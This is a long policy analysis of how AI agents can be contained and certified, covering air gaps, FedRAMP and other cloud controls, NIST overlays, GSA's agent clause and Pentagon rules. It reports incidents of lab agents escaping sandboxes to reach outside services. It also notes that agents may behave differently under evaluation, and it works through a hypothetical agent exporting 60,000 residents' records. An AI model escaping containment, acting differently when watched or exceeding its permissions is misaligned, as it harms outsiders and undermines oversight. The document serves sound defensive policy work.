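An air gap would stop the permits office's agent if its model runs on the developer's servers. If the office ran the model on its own machines, the agent could still review old code or search the archives, and the office could copy approved packages onto an internal server. But the agent couldn't answer residents' emails or update the public website. If agents in general had to be disconnected, a company that sells them would lose most of its product.

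The signatories do not define "cyber-capable", and the number of companies affected depends on what it means. A model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding flaws in it, so a broad reading would cover most coding agents on sale. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, especially if their competitors stayed connected. A reading limited to models that can carry out serious attacks without help would be more realistic, but someone would have to set the threshold and keep updating it.

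The case for an air gap is strongest in laboratory testing, where isolation doesn't inconvenience customers and much of the risk falls on outsiders. Security experts had reached a similar view soon after the Hugging Face break-in. They thought standard network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models with the strongest cyber abilities, according to *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

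Cutting off internet access would also weaken testing, however. AISI, the UK government's tester, had deliberately given its agents internet access to reproduce the tools a real attacker would have. Without it, testers may underestimate what the model can do. They can copy parts of the internet onto a closed network, but this takes work and the copy will always be incomplete. The cyber agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in an obviously sealed environment may not predict behaviour outside it.

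These losses seem worth accepting when a laboratory is measuring how well a model with its safeguards off can attack computers. The laboratory benefits from a more realistic test, but an escape would mostly harm people outside the laboratory. A default also allows exceptions, but the letter doesn't say who could grant them. A workable rule might let a laboratory connect a test if a named executive accepts responsibility in writing and a team that did not build the barrier has tried to break it.

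### What power would the body need?

Writing standards takes expertise and patience, and several organisations already do it without legal authority. Collecting reports of failures is harder because an international body can't oblige companies to report them. The signatories say that organisations "must" report, but governments would have to create that duty in national law or make it a condition of their contracts.

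Civil aviation offers a possible model for dividing the work between an international body and national authorities. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopts common standards, and national authorities apply them to airlines. A country that departs from a standard is supposed to notify the organisation. Under a similar arrangement for AI, national authorities would inspect laboratories, so the international body would not need its own inspectors in each one. Governments would have to be willing to give those authorities access to test networks and logs. The authorities would also need enough skilled staff to understand what they find, and would compete for those staff with the companies they inspect.

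The body would also have to define "containment failure", or its totals would be as hard to compare as those OpenAI gave California and the public. A low threshold would bring in too many trivial reports, while a high one would exclude near misses, which are often the best warning. The body could require a full report whenever an agent reaches a system outside the organisation, and a short monthly count of lesser breaches.

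After California's suit, companies will reasonably worry that their reports will be used as evidence against them. The letter says only that reports should "eventually" become public, which leaves time to repair a flaw before others can exploit it but doesn't settle how courts and regulators may use them. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's long-running confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. A similar rule could protect a laboratory that reports an accidental escape within days. It shouldn't cover deliberate or concealed failures, or prevent victims from seeking compensation.

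Speed may be the most awkward problem, because international standards usually take years to write and a new model can make a barrier obsolete within months. To avoid issuing a standard that is already out of date, the body could publish provisional rules with expiry dates, or specify only the results that containment must achieve and let national authorities update the technical details.

### Is a sandbox enough?

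A deeper objection is that containment might fail no matter how well people standardise it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), about two weeks before the letter became news. He says he tries hard not to work on AI, and he presents himself mainly as a referee of other people's arguments.

His account of the OpenAI incidents lends support to the security engineers. An OpenAI team noticed a warning sign in late May but did nothing about it, and the company acted only in early July, after a system crashed. It then rebuilt the system without fixing a software flaw that had been public for weeks. Ordinary security practice would have dealt with both failures, and an auditor could have checked for them by asking who reads the alerts and how quickly the laboratory installs security updates.

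Pessimists can cite later incidents. Green notes that OpenAI had to pause training of its latest internal model in September, after another agent had reached an outside service. Anthropic found similar incidents of its own. If well-funded laboratories keep having escapes after they know about the danger, better procedures may not be enough.

This evidence can't settle whether a very good sandbox would contain a model, because none of the laboratories seems to have been running one. It does support some caution about connected sandboxes, because they depend on software that may contain undiscovered flaws, and the models under test are getting better at finding such flaws. The same barrier may therefore be adequate for one model and inadequate for its successor. An air gap depends much less on software being free of exploitable flaws, which is another reason to prefer it for the most dangerous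 tests.

Even a perfect sandbox wouldn't stop an agent from misusing the permissions its task needs, so the signatories seem right to insist on alignment as well as containment. That makes the proposed standards body harder to set up, since it would have to assess the sandbox and the model inside it, and very few people are expert in both.

### What governments have taken up

Governments have so far mostly responded with advice. The Australian guidance on testing, published a month after the letter, addresses the same danger. Its four key actions are threat modelling, limited permissions with short-lived credentials, a tested shutdown, and learning from incidents; they do not include an air gap. AISI made a similar choice in its own laboratory, where it tightened controls on internet access with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By the start of October it could resume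 most of its evaluations. These measures are considerable improvements, but they are closer to managed access than to the disconnection the scientists want as a starting point.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate recommended giving agents more autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. The scientists similarly think access should widen as predictability improves, but the Directorate's approach starts with a connected agent on simple tasks. That is a more practical starting point for the permits office. Neither the Directorate nor the scientists have said how much assurance would justify giving an agent more autonomy or access.

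US state laws have made some progress on failure reporting, but the reports go to state officials, who have no duty to pool them internationally. The international body is still only a proposal. One idea for the G7 is a "technology stability board", whose name recalls the Financial Stability Board that the G20 countries set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators and reviews how its members carry out agreed reforms, but it can't force them to comply. A similar board for AI could help governments agree on a definition of containment failure, but it couldn't make laboratories report failures unless its members passed laws to that effect.

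The six agencies behind the May guidance could start sooner. They already write advice together, and they could agree on a common reporting form without a treaty. But a scheme limited to their five countries would receive no reports from laboratories in China, whose agents can reach the same internet. The scientists' list is a little wider because it includes a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

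## FedRAMP and other cloud certifications

Official guidance on containing agents is new, but auditors have spent years checking how cloud services isolate customers from one another. If the permits office buys a hosted agent, the seller will probably answer its security questions with a certificate or audit report from an older cloud scheme. The most detailed of these schemes is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which the US government created in 2011 so federal agencies could share the work of assessing cloud services. A city doesn't have to use FedRAMP, but it can ask sellers for the certificate, and the published rules show what an assessor checks.

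### How a cloud service gets through FedRAMP

A federal agency first rates the potential damage from a leak or loss of its data as low, moderate or high impact. FedRAMP used the same three levels for cloud services until July 2026, when new rules replaced them with certification classes. Classes B, C and D broadly follow the old levels, and Class A is an entry level below them. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that agencies must still rate their own systems.

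The class determines the control baseline, the minimum set of security controls that the provider must address. On the established route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, the controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud services, puts the number of controls at roughly 320. The provider writes down how it meets each one.

An independent assessor then examines the service. FedRAMP must recognise the assessor, and for Classes B to D the provider must apply within three months of the assessment (FedRAMP, 2026). The assessor confirms that the safeguards match their description and work, which the permits office would struggle to do itself. In *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), FedRAMP tells assessors to inspect the safeguards directly, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to rely on documents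 or screenshots.

People often confuse FedRAMP certification with an agency's authorization to operate. Certification means that a service has completed FedRAMP's process, while each agency decides whether to accept the risk of using the service and issues its own authorization. On the older route, a sponsoring agency authorizes the service before FedRAMP certifies it. FedRAMP called its own decision an "authorization" until this year, when it changed the term because too many people thought it had accepted the risk on behalf of the whole government.

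To keep its certificate, the provider must continue to test and monitor the service, undergo regular independent assessments and report incidents. The deadline for reporting some incidents is now as short as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A provider that adds an agent to a certified service must also follow FedRAMP's notification rules for significant changes, so agencies may learn about the agent before the next assessment.

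A reform called 20x, which began as a pilot in 2025, replaces the 320 or so controls with 46 "Key Security Indicators", short statements of the result a provider should achieve. Providers must supply much of their evidence in machine-readable form. For Class C they need at least two automated methods of checking each indicator, and for Class D at least four. Automated checking suits agents well. If someone adds an address to an egress list the day after an annual audit, an automated check could detect it within hours. But the check compares the list with what the provider intended, so it won't flag an address that the provider allowed on purpose but shouldn't have.

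Buyers will see both 20x and Rev5 certificates for some time. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), 20x opened to Class B and C applicants on 31 August 2026, while Class D was still awaiting its pilot when the rules came out. New Rev5 applications end on 11 June 2027, but existing Rev5 certificates stay valid until at least the end of 2028.

### The controls closest to containment

Five SP 800-53 controls matter most for agents. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* gives their current wording and the classes they apply to. NIST's guide for assessors, *800-53a*, describes three ways to check a control: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. The last column of the table below lists typical evidence for each control.

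| Control | What the provider must do | Rev5 classes | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at the system's outer edge and at key points inside; connect to outside networks only through managed interfaces | B, C, D | Network diagrams, firewall rules, and a trial connection that the boundary should refuse |
| SC-39, process isolation | Keep a separate execution domain for each running process | B, C, D | Operating system and virtualization settings, and a test that one process can't alter another |
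| AC-4, information flow | Enforce approved rules on where information may go, inside the system and between connected systems | C, D | The written flow policy, the settings that enforce it, and a trial transfer that breaks it |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access their assigned tasks need | C, D | A list of accounts and permissions with reasons, and an attempt to exceed them |
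| CA-8, penetration testing | Have testers attack the system at set intervals | B, C, D | The testers' scope and findings, and proof that the provider fixed the flaws |

Process isolation (SC-39) is the least demanding of these controls, although its name sounds the most like a sandbox. A provider can meet it by giving each process its own region of memory. Mainstream operating systems already do this, so an agent running directly on a programmer's laptop, with access to every file, could satisfy the control. NIST's explanation, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-39 Mappings*, mentions sandboxing and virtualization as isolation technologies without requiring either. Tarleton State University's *SC-39* requires operating systems that support process isolation, hardware separation mechanisms and a separate execution domain for each process, but each only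 "where feasible".

Boundary protection goes further in Classes C and D, where an addition to SC-7 requires the system to refuse all network traffic except what the provider has specifically allowed. This is close to the egress rule that a buyer of agents would want. Another addition, which applies only in Class D, requires the provider to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data) and to run exfiltration tests. A Class C provider must analyse outgoing traffic for signs of covert exfiltration, so it may detect a leak, but the baseline doesn't require it to run those tests.

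The least-privilege control, AC-6, covers agents because it applies to "processes acting on behalf of users". But Class B includes neither AC-6 nor AC-4. A Class B provider must still enforce the access rules it has approved, but the certificate gives the permits office little assurance that those rules limit an agent to the access it needs. Every class requires penetration testing under CA-8, and Classes C and D add independent testers and exercises that simulate an attacker. CA-8 does not specifically require testers to start with an agent's permissions and see what they can do with them.

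What a control requires also depends on how its blanks are filled in. AC-4, for example, requires a provider to enforce its "organization-defined information flow control policies". Until this year, FedRAMP filled in many such blanks for Rev5 providers. According to its *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026), FedRAMP removed most of its values because providers treated each minimum as a target. If the rule required an action every 30 days, they promised to do it every 30 days, even if their commercial service did it daily.

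That is a good reason to drop a maximum interval for routine maintenance, but a weaker one for leaving an agent's limits open, because the provider can now write a loose policy, enforce it perfectly and satisfy the control. The provider has to record the values it chose, so FedRAMP and the agencies can still read the policy and object. A buyer should ask for that record as well as the certificate.

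The 20x indicators are similarly open-ended. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) includes one on limiting inbound and outbound traffic, which FedRAMP linked to the exfiltration control in October. Another calls for least privilege and "just-in-time" authorization, meaning access that lasts only as long as it is needed. It covers "all user and non-user accounts and services", which plainly includes agents. Neither indicator specifies how much data an agent may read or send before something stops it.

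### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS

A company that sells to city offices is more likely to have a SOC 2 report than a FedRAMP certificate. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes the system that the audit will cover and chooses its own controls. The audit must cover security and can also cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

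ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation seeking certification sets the scope, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to deal with them. It must compare its choices with a list of 93 controls, which includes network segregation and the prevention of data leaks, and justify anything it leaves out. An outside certifier then audits the result.

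This freedom exists because a law firm and a cloud host face different risks, and a single list would suit neither. It becomes a problem when a buyer treats the certificate as evidence about a particular product, because a company could have an ISO certificate for its data centres and launch an agent that falls outside the scope. The permits office should therefore check that the SOC 2 system description or the ISO scope statement names the agent. For ISO, it should also ask for the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the organisation chose and its reasons for any exclusions.

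FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months as one route into Class A. The provider must address some additional rules, including the indicator on network traffic, but it may apply without a FedRAMP-recognised assessor checking the application first. A Class A certificate can therefore be based largely on a SOC 2 audit.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is narrower and stricter. It binds shops and their suppliers through contracts with banks and card companies, which can impose charges or stop a business from taking cards. A business can reduce the part of its network that the standard covers by separating the systems that handle card data from everything else. This segmentation is optional, but if a business relies on it, a penetration tester must try to get across it after any change and at least once a year, or every six months for service providers.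 The tester can be an employee, but not one who runs the network.

An agent standard could usefully borrow the PCI rule that a company can't claim the benefit of a barrier unless someone has tried to get through it. But the PCI tester mainly checks whether an unrelated part of the network can reach the card data. For an agent, the more important test is whether the barrier can be crossed from the inside.

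### An agent with valid credentials

FedRAMP and other cloud certifications were developed mainly to keep outsiders out and to stop one customer from reaching another's data. They also address dishonest staff through access limits and logs. An AI agent is already inside the boundary, with working credentials that someone deliberately gave it.

Suppose the permits office has a hosted agent that answers questions about applications. Its database account can read the names, addresses and phone numbers of all 60,000 applicants in the office's customer table, because a question might concern any of them. The agent can also post documents to an outside file-sharing service the office uses to exchange plans with contractors. A surveyor asks for the contact details of applicants on one street. The agent misunderstands, exports the whole table and shares it with the surveyor's firm.

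The provider kept the office's data separate from every other customer's, and the agent's process stayed in its own execution domain, as SC-39 requires. The transfer went through the managed gateway to a file-sharing service on the list of permitted addresses, so the boundary controls worked too. The office's flow policy allows files to pass from its systems to that service, and the agent's account had permission to read every row it copied. The last penetration test found no way in, nobody broke in, and the logs show an authorised account making an authorised transfer.

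A private company now has the details of 60,000 people, although no isolation control failed. Singh and colleagues point out that isolation mechanisms can support a claim about isolation, but that other claims need further evidence. Here the office needed evidence that the agent would release only the records a request called for, and none of the audits had covered that.

A security engineer could fairly reply that the office set AC-4 and AC-6 too loosely. The agent needs to look up particular applications, so the office could give it a search tool that returns a few records at a time instead of direct access to the table. A tighter flow policy could let the agent share finished plans but block database exports. Either change would have prevented or limited the leak, and neither requires a new kind of control.

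The reply is mostly right, so a government can begin with SP 800-53 and adapt it, as NIST is doing in its draft overlays for agents. But the existing schemes don't ensure that anyone will choose the tight settings. The provider writes its own flow policy, and an assessor who finds the policy loose but well enforced may have no specific rule to cite against it. In this example, the permits office also made some of the choices itself. FedRAMP requires providers to publish a secure configuration guide for their customers, but the provider's assessor doesn't check whether the permits office followed it.

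Tight settings are also harder to choose for some agents than for others. An agent that only answers questions about applications has a predictable task, so a limit of a few records will rarely interfere with its work. The office's coding agent might occasionally have good reason to read the whole table, such as to find out why a report gives the wrong totals. Just-in-time access would help, since the office could grant the permission for that job and let it expire. But somebody would still have to judge each request, which works only if there are few of them.

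Limits on volume matter more for agents than for the office's human clerks, even if the office has managed well enough with clerks who have the same access. A clerk would probably notice that 60,000 names is a strange answer to a question about one street, and could lose the job for ignoring it. An agent can make the mistake in seconds and repeat it until someone intervenes. An outsider could also cause it deliberately with planted instructions.

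Existing schemes could close much of the gap with two additions. The first is a limit, stated in the tender or the standard, on how many personal records an agent may read or send in an hour without fresh approval. FedRAMP's experience suggests that most sellers would set exactly that number. That would be acceptable for this kind of limit, and better than having no limit, provided that whoever writes the rule starts with a low number and allows documented exceptions.

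The second is a test from the inside. The office fills a dummy table with records of invented people and gives a tester the agent's permissions. The tester tries to move the table out through permitted addresses, and the system passes if it blocks the transfer or raises an alarm before more than an agreed number of records have left. Class D providers already have to run exfiltration tests, so a buyer could ask a Class C provider to do the same in the contract. AIUC-1, a private certificate written for agents, could also include such a test.

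### The attempt to certify separation kernels

The United States once tried to certify isolation to a far higher standard than any of these schemes requires. A separation kernel is a small operating system core that divides one computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only where a written policy allows it. An aircraft, for example, may use one to handle both secret and unclassified data on the same machine.

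The US National Security Agency's Information Assurance Directorate set out requirements for separation kernels in the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007). A protection profile lists the security requirements for one type of product under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating hardware and software. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes the 2007 profile as the first high-robustness profile that the US government approved for a product.

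The Separation Kernel Protection Profile required the kernel to separate the partitions, enforce the rules on information flow and apply least privilege. It also required strong evidence, at about level 6 on the Common Criteria assurance scale of 1 to 7. At that level, evaluators expect a mathematical model of the security policy, and the NSA takes part in the evaluation. INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from the American company Green Hills Software, passed in 2008. In Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), a Green Hills marketing director described the company's system as still the only one certified to the profile.

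The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with cost, complexity, scalability and "assurance maintenance" (keeping the evidence up to date) when evaluators applied the profile to complex commercial computers. The agency still considered separation kernels a sound design choice, but it stopped supporting the certification of operating systems on their own and turned to evidence about the whole system in its setting.

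Vendors were still arguing about the decision in 2020. A spokesman for SYSGO, a German competitor of Green Hills, told Aviation Today that an evaluator can't account for the environment in which a customer will use the product. He added that nobody had maintained the old certificates, so flaws found since then remained in the certified versions. Green Hills replied that nobody had publicly reported a vulnerability in its product, and that it gave customers current evidence at the same level. Both companies had a commercial interest, but their claims are compatible. Even if the Green Hills kernel is excellent, a certificate from 2008 is weak evidence about a system assembled in 2020. In 2019 the countries that recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates agreed on a five-year limit for them.

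Five years would be far too long for an agent, because the sandbox software may change every week and the model inside it every few months. The automated checks in 20x reasonably address the maintenance problem, at least for settings that software can read, but they don't solve the problem of the environment. If the permits office's agent had run on a certified separation kernel, the partitions would have held, but the customer table would still have gone out through the file-sharing service because the office's policy allowed files to go there.

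## US federal purchasing rules and NIST's draft controls for agents

A contract can specify the settings that a cloud certificate leaves open. The federal government is the largest buyer in the United States, so if its agencies refused to buy an agent without a tested egress rule, the big sellers would probably build one. A city permits office could then buy the same product.

Before a federal contract can enforce a containment standard for agents, someone with the expertise, most likely NIST, has to write a control for them. An agency then has to select that control, a contract clause has to bind the seller to it, someone has to check compliance, and the contract has to provide a remedy if the seller falls short. The government now has a clause that covers agents by name and provides remedies, but it mainly protects data. NIST has not yet published even a draft of the containment controls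 that such a clause could refer to.

### NIST's unwritten controls

The AI Agent Standards Initiative began on 17 February 2026 under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not yet set any requirements for sellers.

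CAISI had already asked the public in January how to measure and improve the security of agents, with replies due by 9 March, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported. One group of questions covered containment, asking about ways to restrict and monitor an agent's environment, but the request set no requirements. NIST's clearest position on containment is still the voluntary advice on egress rules that it gave with the NSA and CISA. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST also took comments until April on a concept paper about agents' identity. As with the Australian controls, rules for identity are easier to specify than rules for isolation and may well be ready sooner.

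The NIST project that matters most for contracts is a set of overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. Full specification is useful because the catalogue's information-flow control leaves each organisation to define its own policy. An overlay for agents could instead require that an agent send data only to addresses on a written list, and could add a test that starts from the agent's own permissions.

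On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, for "Super Intelligence Systems". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence" and had given his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". The new name doesn't change the work, but a contract that refers to "AI" or "SI" without defining the term could lead to a dispute over which systems it covers.

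NIST's project status page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. The page offers an annotated outline only for predictive AI, which covers models that classify or forecast, so there is no draft text on isolating agents.

The agent volume may not appear for some time. NIST's January outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), places it last of five. NIST intended to issue drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026, but its status page listed neither in late October. It plans to finish the series in 2027, which looks optimistic for the agent volume because the early volumes are apparently late.

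The overlays' stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. That fits the leak of 60,000 applicants' details from the permits office, but it applies less clearly to an agent that attacks an outsider's computer, since the agency's own information might be safe. SP 800-53 asks agencies to consider risks to other organisations, so NIST has a basis for adding limits that protect outsiders, and the events of July 2026 are a good reason to add them.

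Systems of several agents will be even harder to contain. NIST describes them as coordinating their actions toward complex goals with limited human supervision. Sandboxing each agent separately achieves little if one agent can get another with wider permissions to do what it can't. An overlay would have to cover the messages between agents as well as their outside connections.

### What agencies must already ask for

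Federal law already requires agencies to protect their systems with SP 800-53 controls, and the official who authorizes a system could tighten one of those controls for an agent without waiting for NIST to finish its controls for agents. But officials have no ready-made text for this, and nobody has instructed them to write it.

Such an instruction would normally come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. Its memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22, both from April 2025, cover how agencies use and buy AI. Of two later memoranda, M-26-04 deals with bias in language models and M-26-05 with the security of software and hardware. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 contains several AI security provisions for the Pentagon. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, also has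 an older clause on basic computer security. None of these texts requires agents to be isolated as a condition of purchase.

| Text | What it governs | Nearest provision to isolation |
|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 | Agencies' use of AI, with stricter rules for "high-impact" uses | A high-impact system should have, where practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm |
| OMB M-25-22 | Purchases of AI | Contract terms on continued testing and monitoring, and on notice before the seller adds AI features |
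| OMB M-26-04 | Purchases of large language models | None; it concerns truthfulness and ideological neutrality |
| OMB M-26-05 | Security of the software and hardware agencies use | None; each agency decides what assurance it needs |
| FAR clause 52.204-21 | Contractors' own systems that hold federal contract information | Limits on access by users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users"; control of communications at the system's boundaries |
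| 2026 defence act, section 1512 | Pentagon policy on AI security | Protection against threats such as planted instructions and data leakage |
| 2026 defence act, section 1513 | Security framework for AI the Pentagon acquires | Protection of AI systems against tampering and theft, with continuous monitoring |
| 2026 defence act, section 1534 | A Pentagon task force on AI sandboxes | Sandboxes in which staff can experiment and train, not a condition for sellers |

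The fail-safe in M-25-21 comes closest to a containment requirement for agencies, but it applies only to high-impact AI. OMB defines high-impact AI mainly by whether its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The need for containment, however, depends on what an agent has permission to access or change. An agent that recommends whether to grant a benefit would qualify as high-impact, while a coding agent that maintains the benefit's website might not, even though it could delete the site or leak applicants' data.

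The FAR clause, which dates from 2016, is more concrete and lists 15 safeguards drawn from NIST's work. Because it limits "processes" as well as people, it seems to cover an agent that a contractor runs on its own systems. But its requirements are basic, and a contractor could meet them while giving an agent every permission its human operator has.

The FAR is also being rewritten. Rules proposed in June 2026 would gather its scattered security requirements, including those on safeguarding information, into a new Part 40, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). A government-wide containment clause would fit there. The White House's *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026) adds that officials would have to review the rules at least every four years. That would improve a regulation that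 has grown for decades, but a technical rule for agents would need review much sooner.

The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, has other AI questions to settle. In October, industry and legal experts urged it to set standards for AI in procurement, and there was still no federal rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

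### The first clause to name agents

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that the rest of the government buys from. One is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved sellers with agreed terms. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls it the government's largest commercial marketplace. GSA's new AI clause, 552.239-7001, appears to be the first federal acquisition clause to name agents, since an analysis in March 2026 had found none that did.

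GSA published its first draft of the clause on 6 March and a heavily revised one on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It changed the title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to the more accurate "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". In the notice accompanying the June draft, GSA said it might act through formal rulemaking or a deviation (GSA, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). It chose a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts, and the clause took effect on 19 October. Formal rulemaking is to follow.

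The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers purchases of a chatbot, an "agentic system" or a similar product, but only if the language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. A contractor could therefore use a poorly contained agent to write software for an agency without triggering the clause, although the FAR safeguards might still apply to the contractor's systems.

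Several duties in the final clause bear on containment. The seller has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The seller has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause. Hosting and support companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires. This applies least privilege to the companies, but the agent could still have far more access than its task needs. Neither Wiley nor Will describes any duty to run an agent in a sandbox, restrict the addresses it can contact or test whether it can escape.

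GSA first approached the problem in its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The requirement closest to isolation was that the seller keep government data "logically segregated" from other customers' data. The seller also needed written consent to send the data outside "agreed-upon premises or authorized services" and had to log any human access. Agents had to summarise their intermediate steps so that officials could follow what they had done.

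That wording would have given the permits office a decent argument after its leak, though perhaps not a winning one. In the provider's favour, it had segregated the data, and the office itself had authorised the file-sharing service. But the draft also required continuous monitoring to protect against disclosure resulting from "human or machine error", and an agent that misreads a request and exports a whole table has made a machine error. The provider would reply that it monitored the system and that the draft set no deadline for an alarm. A limit on the number of records the agent could export would have settled the point.

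The draft also defined "Data Outputs", which the government would own, to include any "action produced by the AI System". GSA had extended a clause designed for data to cover agents, so the draft treated an agent's action as a kind of record to protect. This matters little for a chatbot, but a buyer of an agent that can delete a database also needs terms that limit the agent's actions.

The March draft allowed an agency placing an order to agree with the seller to supplement several parts of the clause, including the rules on handling data. An agency could have used this to add an egress list or a cap on exports without waiting for GSA. The same approach works in most negotiated contracts, but each agency has to know what to ask for.

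The result matters to city governments because federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through the Schedule. The March draft's definition of "Government" seems broad enough to include them. If GSA added a containment requirement, the permits office could benefit from it without having to negotiate one itself.

### The Pentagon's provisions

The defence act for 2026 goes further toward a purchasing requirement than OMB does. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and then write it into the defence acquisition rules. A containment standard could become binding by much the same route. The section also encourages the Pentagon to build on existing schemes, such as its certification programme for contractors.

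But Congress was mainly worried that an adversary would steal or sabotage the Pentagon's AI. The framework is supposed to address insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. The previous year's act similarly directed the NSA's AI Security Center to produce guidance on protecting AI from manipulation. A laboratory that secures its premises and model weights could do well under such a framework and still let its agents reach systems they shouldn't.

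Some safeguards serve both purposes. Controlling outgoing traffic, for example, makes it harder for a thief to remove model weights and for an agent to send data where it shouldn't. Section 1512, on Pentagon policy, comes closer to addressing containment, because protection against planted instructions has to include some limit on what a deceived agent can do. The Pentagon could cover containment under either section, but the act doesn't require it to.

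President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks the order gave agencies, including 30-day deadlines to prioritise the security of national security and Pentagon systems. Such deadlines can produce a policy quickly, but 30 days is hardly enough time to develop and test a new technical control. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, which sets a new framework for procurement, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

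### Who checks, and what a breach costs

GSA's clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase broad enough to include containment. The March draft required sellers to provide tools for running the government's benchmarks on the product in use, which is better than relying on a seller's demonstration.

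A benchmark is a poor test of a barrier because it usually scores a model's results on a set of tasks. Testers need to test containment from inside the barrier, with the agent's own permissions. On a hosted service, that could put other customers at risk, so a seller would reasonably want to control when and how it happens. The contract should therefore provide a separate copy of the system on which testers may attack the barrier.

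Few agencies have staff who can do this. Under OMB's M-25-21, an agency that can't inspect a model may test it by sending queries and observing the outputs. From the outputs, an official can learn little about which addresses an agent could have contacted but didn't. CAISI has more of the necessary expertise, but it can't inspect every deployment. FedRAMP's recognised assessors could do more of this work if the rules required them to start from the agent's permissions.

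The June executive order gives agencies another opportunity for testing, since it asks developers to give the government a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Agencies could use this access to learn how good a model is at escaping a sandbox, and so how strong a barrier it needs, but they can't learn from it whether a particular seller has built that barrier.

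If a seller breaches the clause, the government can suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the seller fixed its performance problems. The new wording helps in an emergency, when nobody should have to prove a fault before stopping an agent. But the right to suspend depends on having a working way to stop the model, and Will reports no requirement that the seller demonstrate one.

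The government can also terminate the contract for cause and recover the cost of removing the system. In the March draft, the seller owed those costs only for breaching the "unbiased AI" principles, so a security failure would not have triggered them. The final clause caps them at 25% of the affected order, or $50,000 on a $200,000 order. That may be enough for a chatbot, but an agent with write access to an agency's systems could be expensive to remove. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies a year of their chat products for $1, and the cap on such an order would be 25 cents. The cap applies only to decommissioning costs, and other contract remedies may remain.

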